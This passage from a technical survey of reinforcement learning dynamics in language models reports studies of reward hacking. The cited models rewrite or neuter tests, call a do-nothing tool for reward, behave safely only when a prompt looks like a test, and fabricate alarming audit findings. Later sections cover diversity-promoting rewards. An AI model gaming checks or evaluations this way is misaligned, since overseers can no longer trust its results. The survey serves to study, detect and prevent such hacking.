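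It is less clear how different the preserved methods are. In one worked example, the trained model had to find the eighth term of a geometric sequence, and three of its ten answers used one strategy while seven used another. Both strategies find the common ratio and put it into the same formula. One simplifies the powers before multiplying, and the other multiplies everything out and then reduces the fraction.

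## How training settles on an exploit

In reward hacking, the model earns high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The behaviour that earns the reward, such as deleting a failing test, is called an exploit. Unlike the answers that survived training in the earlier cases, an exploit does not attempt the task.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment that makes hacking easy to count. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and has to combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target. It can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test, so it can pass by writing a correct expression, changing the target to something easier, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. Training rewards a passed test. A separate program, not used in training, checks the expression against the original puzzle. An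 answer that passes the test but fails this check counts as a hack.

The model first samples an exploit by chance. If the exploit receives more reward than honest attempts, the updates make it more likely until it takes over. The same process narrows a policy onto good answers, so whether a run ends in an exploit depends mostly on whether the model samples one and how much reward the exploit receives.

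### How long a takeover takes

Suppose an exploit makes up 1 in 10,000 of a model's answers and always earns 1, while honest attempts succeed half the time and therefore average 0.5. Under replicator dynamics, the log odds of exploiting over trying honestly grow in proportion to the reward gap Δ. With step size η, going from a share p to a share q takes

n = [log((1 − p)/p) + log(q/(1 − q))] / (ηΔ) updates.

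If η is 0.2, then ηΔ is 0.1 and the exploit's odds grow by about 10.5% per update. The exploit makes up only 1% of answers after 46 updates, but half after 92 and 99% after 138.

The formula lets the exploit grow at every update, even if none of the sampled answers contains it. A real training program learns only from its samples. With 256 answers per update, the wait for the first exploit can be much longer than the growth that follows:

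| Starting share | Updates to reach half, by the formula | Average wait for the first sample, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 46 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 | 40 |
| 1 in 1 million | 138 | 3,900 |
| 1 in 100 million | 184 | 390,000 |

A run of 300 updates has only about a 7% chance of ever sampling the one-in-a-million exploit.

A single sample may not be enough either. The plain gradient weights each answer by how often the model samples it. At the same step size, it would need about 50,000 updates, rather than 92, to raise the exploit's probability from 1 in 10,000 to one half. GRPO probably needs a number somewhere between the two. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which favours rare successes. An exploit that is the only success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 if half the group succeeds.

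The Countdown-Code runs show how much the starting share matters. Khalifa and colleagues first applied GRPO directly to eight instruction-tuned models. Two learned to exploit the test, and the other six got better at the puzzles.

They then took models that hadn't hacked and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes tampered with the files when it couldn't find an answer. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but several picked up the exploit within 100 steps. Two of the larger models peaked at 80–90% hacking during training. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, possibly because of differences in its earlier training.

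In another comparison, 5%, 10% or 20% of 2,000 demonstrations were hacks. A three-billion-parameter Llama model ended at about 80% hacking in all three cases, and a higher percentage only made hacking take over sooner, as the formula predicts. But the formula doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% hacking when 5% of the demonstrations were hacks, and at around 50% when the percentage was higher.

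### Why the exploit pays better

A correct answer gets the same reward as an exploit, so on a single puzzle, replicator dynamics would keep the ratio between them constant. If the model starts out solving the puzzle half the time and exploiting the test once in 10,000 tries, exploits would make up 0.02% of its answers once training has eliminated the failed ones.

The exploit has an advantage because rewriting the test works on every puzzle, so every puzzle reinforces it. An expression that solves one puzzle is useless for the next. Redwood Research describes the general argument as a behavioral selection model, in which how far a pattern of reasoning spreads depends on how much it causes behaviour that training selects and on how likely the pattern was beforehand. *Physics of RL* applies a toy version of this model to reasoning about the reward itself. Such reasoning can start out rarer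 than the alternatives and still dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough.

The exploit's final share of answers also depends on how quickly the model learns to do the task. In the example above, each update adds η times the honest failure rate to the exploit's log odds. If that failure rate starts at 50% and halves every 100 updates, the exploit ends up with 99.5% of the answers, compared with about 12% if the rate halves every 50 updates.

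Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, found this dependence in practice. They trained two models of three and four billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems, and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests. Nobody told the models to do so. Training went through three phases, which recurred across five random seeds for each model:

- In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still contained checks that their own programs failed.
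- Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always passed.

With easy and medium problems, the four-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never went back to hacking. The smaller model solved fewer problems and still went back to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned in both models. This result is better evidence than the one from changing the difficulty, because the limit reduces the reinforcement for honest work without changing the problems.

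An exploit can take over even when honest work would have earned more reward. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter agent to make slide presentations using 14 tools in *Learning to Present*. One of the tools, review_deck, reported on the slides without changing them. It always succeeded, and every successful call earned a bonus of 0.01. Tools that created slides could fail, and failures reduced the reward.

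| Training steps | Average training reward | Presentation quality at a nearby checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 150–199 | −0.66 | 0.724 (step 200) |
| 250–299 | −0.38 | 0 (step 300) |
| 500 onward | about −0.1 | 0 (step 1,000) |

By step 1,000, the agent called review_deck on all 35 turns and made no slides, for a total reward of 0.35. The step rewards add up the changes in quality, so a presentation as good as those at step 200 would have earned about 0.72, twice as much, before small bonuses and penalties.

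The likely reason is that GRPO compared completions limited to 1,024 tokens, which is probably too short for a full presentation. It compared only two per prompt, so any difference in reward became an advantage of +1 for one and −1 for the other, and avoiding a failed call counted as much as a large improvement in the slides. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the small groups, the bonus and the absence of a KL penalty, but they didn't test these factors separately.

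### The Price equation

Updates also increase the frequency of any other traits the rewarded answers share. In 1970, the biologist George Price published an equation for how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for training.

Give each answer y a score s(y) for some trait, for example 1 if it contains an exploit and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's level is T = E[s], the average score under the current policy. Let ω(y) be the factor by which an update multiplies the answer's probability. The new probabilities must also add up to 1, so E[ω] = 1. If the update changes the scores themselves by Δs, the new trait level is E[ω(s + Δs)], and the change is

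ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs] = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when the answers that gain probability tend to have the trait. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the trait score for the same text. It is zero for traits that depend only on the text, such as whether a program rewrites a test. It can matter for traits measured inside the network, because an update can change the internal activity that the same text produces.

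For a small step under replicator dynamics, ω is approximately 1 + ηA, where A is the advantage. If a share p of answers has the trait, the equation becomes

ΔT ≈ η p(1 − p)(average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

Suppose 20% of answers have a trait and average a reward of 0.7, while the rest average 0.5. With η = 0.2, the share of answers with the trait rises by 0.64 percentage points in one update, whether or not the trait caused the higher reward. If no answers have the trait (p = 0), it can't spread.

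Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the spread or decline of a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target. Their biological example is the silver foxes of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev. He bred them only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

### Learning to follow the hint

To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", except in a control condition. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time in the other five conditions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They ran each condition with three random seeds, and each run had 100 updates with 128 sampled answers per update.

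The models then answered 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. The test measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. In the other conditions, including the control, the hints had almost no influence at the end.

The dividing line makes sense because, with four options, following a hint that is right 25% of the time brings no more reward than guessing. A model that always follows hints that are right half the time scores 50%, which a model that had learned the arithmetic would easily beat, so the 50% condition looks like premature convergence on a shortcut.

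Hint-following is a less clear example of hitchhiking in the biological sense, because following the hints probably made the model right more often, whereas floppy ears did not make the foxes tamer. The reward reinforced hint-following indirectly, much as it reinforces an exploit.

The final estimates from the Price equation differed from the measured changes by less than 0.033, which shows that a modest number of samples is enough to estimate the covariance. This close match isn't evidence for the equation itself, which is true by definition. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting tool that can't forecast a training run, because the covariance changes as the policy does.

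In a second experiment, they applied the equation to features inside a two-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components. To keep the transmission term at zero, they trained only the layers above the one they were measuring. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change happened within about five updates, but accuracy kept improving after that. The estimated changes per update correlated at 0.98 with the measured ones.

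The covariance gives the total effect of an update on a trait but doesn't separate its causes. Many existing arguments about how misaligned traits spread are only qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several training pipelines and models. They want to find the pressure that favours a misaligned trait and remove it.

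### Exploits that accompany good answers

If selection acts on averages, an exploit should spread sooner when it tends to occur in good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a deliberately biased judge. They used GRPO to train a four-billion-parameter model on open-ended tasks, with a language model scoring the answers against a list of criteria. They added a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and recorded the original score separately.

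They dated the start of hacking to the step at which two things had happened: the gap between the biased and original scores had passed a threshold, and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. For the three instruction-following runs in which hacking occurred, the results were:

| Rewarded feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
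| A fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones. Three runs on health questions showed the same ordering, and hacking started between steps 68 and 460. Hacking never appeared in the other two of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues suspect the model produced those features too rarely to discover the bonus.

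Six successful runs is a small sample, and the features also differ in how hard they are to produce. When asked directly, the model followed the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Hacking through the format also grew more slowly once it began.

### Catching an exploit early

The training reward can't be used to detect an exploit taking over, because it rises as that happens. Its variance can also mislead. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam at first thought the high variance at step 300 showed healthy diversity, but it came from leftover behaviour of the base model.

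Ordinary benchmarks may not show the problem either. In the run that rewarded self-praise on instruction-following tasks, the model scored 23.7% on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3% after training without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general test judged by a language model, it scored 10.5, slightly above its 10.3 before training.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 by a team led by Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, reports the same difficulty. The team built four "vulnerability games", each with a different flaw:

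- The writing style of a prompt indicated whether the model was in a test-like situation, so it could learn to behave safely only there.
- The model reported whether its own answers were correct, and audits were rare.
- The reward for a summary depended on how many word sequences it shared with a reference text.
- The model submitted its code in a data file that also contained an editable score.

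Models often learned to exploit the flaws, and their normal task scores sometimes stayed the same or improved. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, the models discovered the first two exploits by chance, and training then amplified them. Copying word sequences earned reward from the start, so models didn't need to discover that exploit by chance.

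Developers therefore have to look for exploits directly, and the number of answers they check limits how early they can find one. A check of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including an exploit that makes up 1% of them. In the example with ηΔ = 0.1, an exploit at 1% grows to half of all answers in 46 updates. Checking 3,000 answers gives the same chance of catching it at 0.1%, but that is only 23 updates earlier.

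An exploit is harder to recognise when nobody knows what it will look like. In Countdown-Code, every hack edits a file in a forbidden way, so comparing files catches it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Their first two reward designs taught it to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better. To see what the different versions had learned, they used a more general method than file comparison. They had a language model summarise the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, grouped the summaries into 14 types, and tracked each type's share over training. A sudden rise in one type would be a reason to read examples of it, even if nobody had anticipated the exploit.

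Wu and Tang looked for a signal of hacking inside the model. They wrote pairs of sentences on everyday subjects that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the differences in the model's internal activity to get a "shortcut" direction. During training, activity along this direction rose with the hacking rate, and tracked it more closely than similar directions for deception and awareness of evaluation did. Because the two rose together, the result is better evidence that the signal can detect hacking than that it can warn of it early.

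They also used the signal to reduce the reward of suspicious answers during training:

| Model | Hacking rate, no intervention | Hacking rate, reduced reward | Problems solved without test access, no intervention | Problems solved without test access, reduced reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |

### When exploits do not take over

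The easiest protection is to keep an exploit too rare for the model to sample. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the o4-mini solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. The filter requires a reliable check of every demonstration, but each needs to be checked only once.

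Another approach is to penalize the exploit. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of any detected hack. By the replicator argument, a penalty of 0.25 still leaves exploits earning 0.75, which is more than honest attempts earn on average until the model solves three quarters of the puzzles. Larger penalties did suppress hacking more, and honest performance continued to improve. Telling the model not to edit the tests suppressed hacking faster but damaged its performance, and with the stricter of two instructions, the share of puzzles it solved fell to zero.

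*Right in the Right Way* (2026) added a second reward, learned from demonstrations, to the reward based on test results. On Countdown-Code, the model trained with both rewards hacked very little and was nearly as accurate as a model trained on the true reward. The method worked even though 10% of the demonstrations were hacks, but it depends on most demonstrations showing the desired behaviour.

An exploit also spreads less if it works on only some tasks. Suppose it succeeds on 30% of tasks and earns nothing on the rest, while honest attempts succeed half the time on both kinds of task. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart earns less reward on average by exploiting, so training selects against the exploit. If the model can tell them apart, the exploit can still take over on the 30% of tasks where it works.

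A model may carry over a general tendency to exploit rather than a specific trick. After learning to override the tests in Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B began to hard-code the expected outputs of visible tests on HumanEval. Among its solutions that passed those tests, the share that did this or something similar rose from 3% to 38%. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes transfer between exploits in the vulnerability games as "structured but limited". IBM Research's own article is less cautious and calls the exploits general skills.

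MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks also sabotaged safety-related code and cooperated with malicious users in unrelated settings, according to Khalifa and colleagues. But Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports a different result from 2026, when Qi and others at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on deliberately flawed tasks. It says that this model cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model, except when the researchers made an ethical question look like a graded task.

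## Rewarding an answer for differing from the others

An ordinary reward gives an answer the same score whether the model produces it 1% or 99% of the time, so a method or an exploit keeps its advantage as it becomes more common. A frequency-dependent reward is lower for common answers. Evolutionary algorithms have used such rewards since the 1980s, and several groups have recently built versions for language models.

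### Fitness sharing

Goldberg and Richardson proposed fitness sharing in 1987 as a way to spread a population over several optima, according to *An Evolutionary Algorithm with Advanced Goal and Priority Specification for Multi-objective Optimization* (2011). Candidates that resemble each other have to share their score. *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (2016) gives the usual formula:

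F′(i) = F(i) / Σ sh(d(i, j)), summed over every candidate j in the population,

where F(i) is candidate i's original score and d(i, j) is the distance between two candidates. The sharing function sh(d) equals 1 − (d/σ)^α when d is no more than a chosen radius σ, and 0 otherwise. With α = 1, an exact copy adds 1 to the denominator and a candidate half a radius away adds 0.5. The sum includes i itself, so a candidate with no neighbours keeps its full score.

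When the candidates fall into separate clusters, or niches, a simpler version divides each candidate's score by the number of candidates in its niche, as in *A comparison of different types of Niching Genetic Algorithms for variable selection* (2020). Suppose a population of 30 has two niches, with original scores of 1.0 and 0.5. If 25 candidates are in the better niche, each gets 1.0/25 = 0.04, while the five in the other each get 0.5/5 = 0.10, so selection favours the worse niche. The niches balance at 20 and 10 candidates, when each candidate gets 0.05. In general, the shared scores are equal when each niche's size is proportional to its original score.

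Replicator dynamics gives the same result. If answer i has probability p_i and earns r_i/p_i, the average reward is Σ p_k · r_k/p_k = Σ r_k, which we can call S. The equation becomes

dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i/p_i − S) = r_i − S p_i,

so every probability moves towards r_i/S, and its distance from that value shrinks as exp(−St). Take two equally good answers that start at 99% and 1%. Ordinary replicator dynamics would leave their ratio at 99 to 1 forever. With sharing, the rare answer reaches 43% after one unit of time. As with exploits, though, a very rare answer can't start to spread until the model has sampled it.

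### Dividing the reward by frequency

IPS-GRPO, the method that Sinha and colleagues compared with FlowRL, applies the same idea to language models. IPS stands for inverse probability scaling. The method divides each answer's reward by the frequency of its outcome in a group of G answers, with a floor ε on the frequency to keep the result from getting too large. If m answers have the same outcome, its frequency is m/G and the reward r becomes Gr/m. This is fitness sharing multiplied by the constant G, with a radius so small that only answers with the same outcome share a reward.

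In the rectangle example from the first section, two of the four answers used the quadratic equation and one used the factor search. If "outcome" means the method, the two quadratic answers each get a scaled reward of 2 and the factor search answer gets 4.

The average scaled reward, Σ r_k, is the same for every policy, so IPS-GRPO can't work by maximising it. It works because the program treats the measured frequencies as constants when it computes the gradient. Sinha and colleagues prove that the reward-proportional distribution is then a resting point under the plain gradient too.

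On the puzzles with many valid solutions, IPS-GRPO found 43.9% of the valid causal graphs, 90.0% of the three-dimensional structures and 60.7% of the Boolean expressions, roughly three to six times as many as GRPO. It also reached all the good regions of the grid on which GRPO and FlowRL had collapsed. In the grid world with two end points, it kept visiting both, though it settled on a few paths to each.

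Sinha and colleagues also added the scaling to REINVENT, a standard reinforcement learning method for designing molecules. With a budget of 10,000 evaluations, the number of distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 rose from 5,695 to 7,371, and the number above 0.85 rose from 418 to 1,580. In a second task with half the budget, REINVENT found one molecule above 0.80, while IPS-GRPO found 1,478.

The results depend heavily on group size. On the causal graphs, groups of four recovered 17.6% of the solutions, barely more than GRPO's 16.0%. Groups of 16 recovered between 33% and 44%, depending on the floor, and larger groups did no better.

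IPS-GRPO also works only when outcomes repeat. If all G answers are long texts with different wording, each has a frequency of 1/G, so every reward grows by the same factor and the scaling has no effect. For essays or worked solutions, a program needs a way to decide which answers count as the same.

### Measuring the distance between answers

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to judge whether two answers are equivalent. Their method, DARLING, multiplies an answer's quality score by the share of the other answers in its group that the classifier considers different. An incorrect solution to a mathematics problem has a quality score of zero, so it earns no reward however different it is from the others.

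The model was an eight-billion-parameter Llama, trained on general chat prompts with eight answers per prompt. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers. The last column comes from NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten answers to an open-ended prompt are meaningfully different.

| Model | Win rate | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
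| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and the third row shows that this change accounts for more than half of its gain in win rate over GRPO. The change does little for diversity by itself, but putting the division back into DARLING reduced its number of distinct answers to 3.35.

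On four sets of competition mathematics problems, a four-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING averaged 26.9% pass@1 and 61.0% pass@128, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% when trained with GRPO. The gains for a 14-billion-parameter model were 1.9 and 10.2 percentage points.

EVOL-RL, which Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, describe as combining selection with variation, is for problems whose correct answers the trainer doesn't have. It treats the most common final answer in the group as correct. Training on this signal alone makes the model more and more confident in whatever it already tends to say. EVOL-RL therefore also rewards reasoning that differs from the rest of the group:

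- An answer that agrees with the majority earns between 0.5 and 1.
- An answer that disagrees earns between −1 and −0.5.
- An answer without a valid number earns −1.

An answer's novelty determines where its reward falls within its range. The program uses an embedding model to compare the texts, then averages an answer's mean similarity to the others on its side of the vote with its highest similarity to any other answer. The answer with the lowest average in each range gets the highest reward in that range. Since the ranges don't overlap, novelty can never outweigh agreement with the majority.

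The method also uses an entropy bonus and a higher upper clipping limit. Zhou and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on problems from either AIME 2024 or MATH-500, without giving it the answers, then tested it on AIME 2025. Each cell in the table gives pass@1 followed by pass@16. Before training, the model scored 5.5% on pass@1 and 30.0% on pass@16.

| Version | Trained on AIME 2024 | Trained on MATH-500 |
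|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 4.6%, 18.5% | 7.2%, 29.9% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1%, 42.0% | 16.1%, 41.9% |
| Without the novelty reward | 15.9%, 37.4% | 11.1%, 34.8% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 6.6%, 27.8% | 14.7%, 34.3% |
| Without the higher clipping limit | 8.1%, 31.1% | 11.4%, 31.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures for the model trained on AIME 2024, 16.4% and 37.9%.)

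The improvement over majority voting is large, but much of it doesn't come from the novelty reward. In the AIME 2024 runs, removing that reward lowered pass@1 by about one percentage point, while removing either of the other two parts eliminated most of the gain. Novelty mattered more in the MATH-500 runs. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the easier problems let the model settle on one template.

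### Scoring a whole set of answers

A program can score several answers together instead of adjusting the reward of each one. In pass@k training, a set of k answers earns a reward of 1 if at least one of them is correct. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) justifies this by noting that people often sample several answers and look for one that works.

In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) derive the credit each answer receives on a problem the model solves with probability p. A correct answer receives (1 − p)^k and a wrong one receives −p(1 − p)^(k−1). These are the ordinary advantages, 1 − p and −p, multiplied by (1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, that factor is 0.70 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.008 for one it solves half the time.

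So pass@k training moves effort from easy problems to hard ones, much like the Bayesian Boundary Gating of Yuan and colleagues. It doesn't favour a second correct method over more copies of the first, but it can preserve methods indirectly by stopping the model from training further on problems it already solves. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that it made models explore more varied outputs, which improved their ability to exploit what they had learned.

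A polychromic objective rewards a model for finding more than one method. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, score a set of attempts by multiplying its average reward by the share of attempts that are distinct, and give every attempt in the set the same credit. They tested this on agents that follow instructions in a grid of rooms, counting two attempts as distinct if they visited different rooms. On one task, the success rate was 80.2%, compared with 73.0% for REINFORCE and 46.2% for PPO. When the agents had to start from an unfamiliar room, the success rate was 60.6%, compared with 41.3% for REINFORCE and 21.1% for PPO. The method requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, so that the agent can try several continuations from the same point.

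Poly-EPO adapts the objective to language models. The program samples N answers per prompt, and a language model groups them by reasoning strategy. The program then scores subsets of n answers, and an answer's advantage is the average score of the subsets that contain it, minus the average score of all subsets. Here are the advantages of the four rectangle answers under each rule, if the judge considers the wrong answer a third method and Poly-EPO uses subsets of two:

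| Answer | GRPO | IPS-GRPO | DARLING | Poly-EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic equation | +0.58 | 0 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Quadratic equation, reworded | +0.58 | 0 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Factor search | +0.58 | +1.41 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Wrong answer | −1.73 | −1.41 | −0.58 | −0.17 |

The columns have different scales, so values can be compared only within a column. All three diversity rules reinforce the factor search more than the quadratic equation.

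Under polychromic objectives, unlike DARLING, a wrong answer can gain from being unusual. Suppose three of four answers use the same correct method, the fourth is wrong in a new way, and the answers are scored in subsets of three. The subset of three correct answers scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, and each subset with the wrong answer scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. The wrong answer's advantage is +0.028, and each correct answer's is −0.009. Orney and colleagues want this effect because a promising method may fail the first few times a model tries it.

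The drawback is clearest on a problem with only one correct method. If every wrong answer counts as a new strategy and the model is right with probability a, the expected score of a set of n answers is a[n − (n − 1)a]/n. This is highest at a = n/(2(n − 1)), which is 75% for sets of three and 67% for sets of four, and approaches 50% for large sets. The best policy under this objective would therefore get the problem wrong some of the time, even if the model could always solve it. This is a worst case, since wrong answers often use the same strategy as correct ones, and the judge would then group them together.

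In practice, Orney and colleagues found no such loss. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. Poly-EPO's pass@k was up to 20% higher than the baselines', and its accuracy under majority voting was equal or better. By k = 32, the untrained model had overtaken both GRPO and a version of GRPO with an added diversity bonus in pass@k. Poly-EPO also steadily increased the number of strategies among correct answers, but unlike the pass@k results, that count came from the same model that supplied the training signal.

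### How GRPO weakens a diversity reward

Most of these methods compute a reward that depends on the group and then pass it to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that this subtraction changes what the model learns.

Take a group of K answers. For any answer y, let own(y) be the reward it can expect for itself, and let ext(y) be the total reward that the other K − 1 answers can expect when y is in the group. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage for answer k is

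r_k − (r_1 + … + r_K)/K = [(K − 1)/K] × [r_k − (sum of the other rewards)/(K − 1)].

Averaged over the other answers in the group, the credit GRPO gives y is proportional to own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1). But making y more likely changes both its own reward and the rewards of its groupmates, so the update that raises the group's average reward should use own(y) + ext(y). GRPO weights the effect on groupmates by −1/(K − 1) instead of the correct +1.

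With an ordinary reward, ext(y) is the same for every y and drops out, so the subtraction is normally harmless. With a diversity reward, an unusual answer also makes the other answers in its group more unusual, and GRPO penalises it for that. Gao and colleagues compare the result to a tournament in which each answer competes against the others, a pressure that also occurs in small biological populations.

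For a bonus based on pairs of answers, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let each answer earn its quality plus λ times its average distance from its groupmates, and let D(y) be the average distance between y and a random answer. The bonus adds λD(y) to own(y). Each groupmate's bonus also includes its distance from y, with weight 1/(K − 1), so the K − 1 groupmates together gain another λD(y), plus a constant. The correct update therefore gives the distance a weight of 2λ. GRPO gives it λ − λ/(K − 1), which is the following share of the correct weight:

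(K − 2) / (2(K − 1)).

This is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and it never reaches 1/2. In a group of two, both answers get the same bonus, so the bonus cancels when GRPO subtracts the average.

The same reasoning helps explain why IPS-GRPO did so poorly in small groups. In a group of two, matching answers have equal rewards and zero advantage. If the answers differ, both rewards double, so the advantages are exactly twice those of ordinary GRPO and the model has no extra reason to diversify. If advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, an answer with probability p in a group of K gets credit proportional to r[1 − (1 − p)^(K−1)]/p, where full sharing would give r/p. In groups of four, two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.5 would settle at probabilities of 81% and 19%. Groups of 16 would come very close to the reward-proportional split of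 67% and 33%.

### A case with four options

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on a choice between four options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. An answer also earned a bonus equal to the share of its groupmates that chose something else, so λ = 1. Two random answers differ with probability 1 − Σp_i², and the average reward is

Σ p_i f_i + 1 − Σ p_i²,

where f_i is the quality of option i. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another brings no gain, so f_i − 2p_i must have the same value, ν, for every option. This gives p_i = (f_i − ν)/2, and since the probabilities add up to 1, ν = −0.075. The best option gets 53.75%.

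GRPO with groups of four keeps a third of the bonus, so the quantity that must be equal is f_i − (2/3)p_i. Its value is now 0.417, and the options with qualities of 0.2 and 0 fall below it and disappear. The remaining two get 87.5% and 12.5%. The full results are:

| Update | Quality 1 | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.2 | Quality 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 53.75% | 28.75% | 13.75% | 3.75% |
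| GRPO, groups of 8 | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Gao and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on this task, its final probabilities closely matched these predictions. With groups of two, GRPO put all the probability on the best option, even with λ = 5.

The "true optimum" is best only if the bonus is the right size. Its average quality is 0.71, compared with 0.94 for GRPO in groups of four, and it sometimes picks the worthless option. A developer who has raised λ until the results looked good may have unknowingly corrected for GRPO's error. In this example, tripling λ in groups of four gives exactly the right update.

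Raising λ can't help in groups of two, and it can't fully correct a reward like DARLING's, which multiplies an answer's quality by its distance from another answer. But the loss can be small. Gao and colleagues calculate that GRPO reaches 93% of the best possible group reward with a same-or-different classifier and groups of eight, which is how Li and colleagues ran DARLING. DARLING's good results are therefore compatible with the theorem. With graded quality scores and continuous distances, they calculate that GRPO reaches only 70%.

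### Team-GRPO

The correction that Gao and colleagues propose, Team-GRPO, gives each answer credit for what it adds to the group. Let R(S) be the total reward of a set of answers S, computed as if S were the whole group. The advantage of answer k in group 𝒢 is

A_k = R(𝒢) − [K/(K − 1)] × R(𝒢 without k),

which is K times the change in the group's average reward when k joins it. The second term doesn't depend on answer k, so, like any ordinary baseline, it leaves the expected update unchanged. The first term contains the rewards of all the groupmates, so their gains count in full.

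Suppose a group contains three copies of an answer with quality 1 and one different answer with quality 0.2, again with λ = 1. Each copy gets a reward of 1 + 1/3, and the different answer gets 0.2 + 1. The average is 1.3, so GRPO gives the different answer an advantage of −0.1. But without that answer, the group would average 1, since three copies get no bonus. Team-GRPO therefore gives the different answer an advantage of 4 × (1.3 − 1) = +1.2.

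When rewards are based on pairs of answers, the program already has the distances it needs, so the method requires no further calls to a reward model or judge. In groups of two, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare, so the program uses an estimate from the remaining answer and the rest of the batch. Poly-EPO follows the same gradient, but it needs more samples than there are answers in the set it scores.

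The first large test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers would match the survey's distribution. The reward for each answer was twice the share of people who chose the same option, minus the share of the other answers in its group that gave that option. Gao and colleagues measured the squared distance between the model's distribution and the survey's on 510 questions that weren't in the training data. Before training, it was 0.197.

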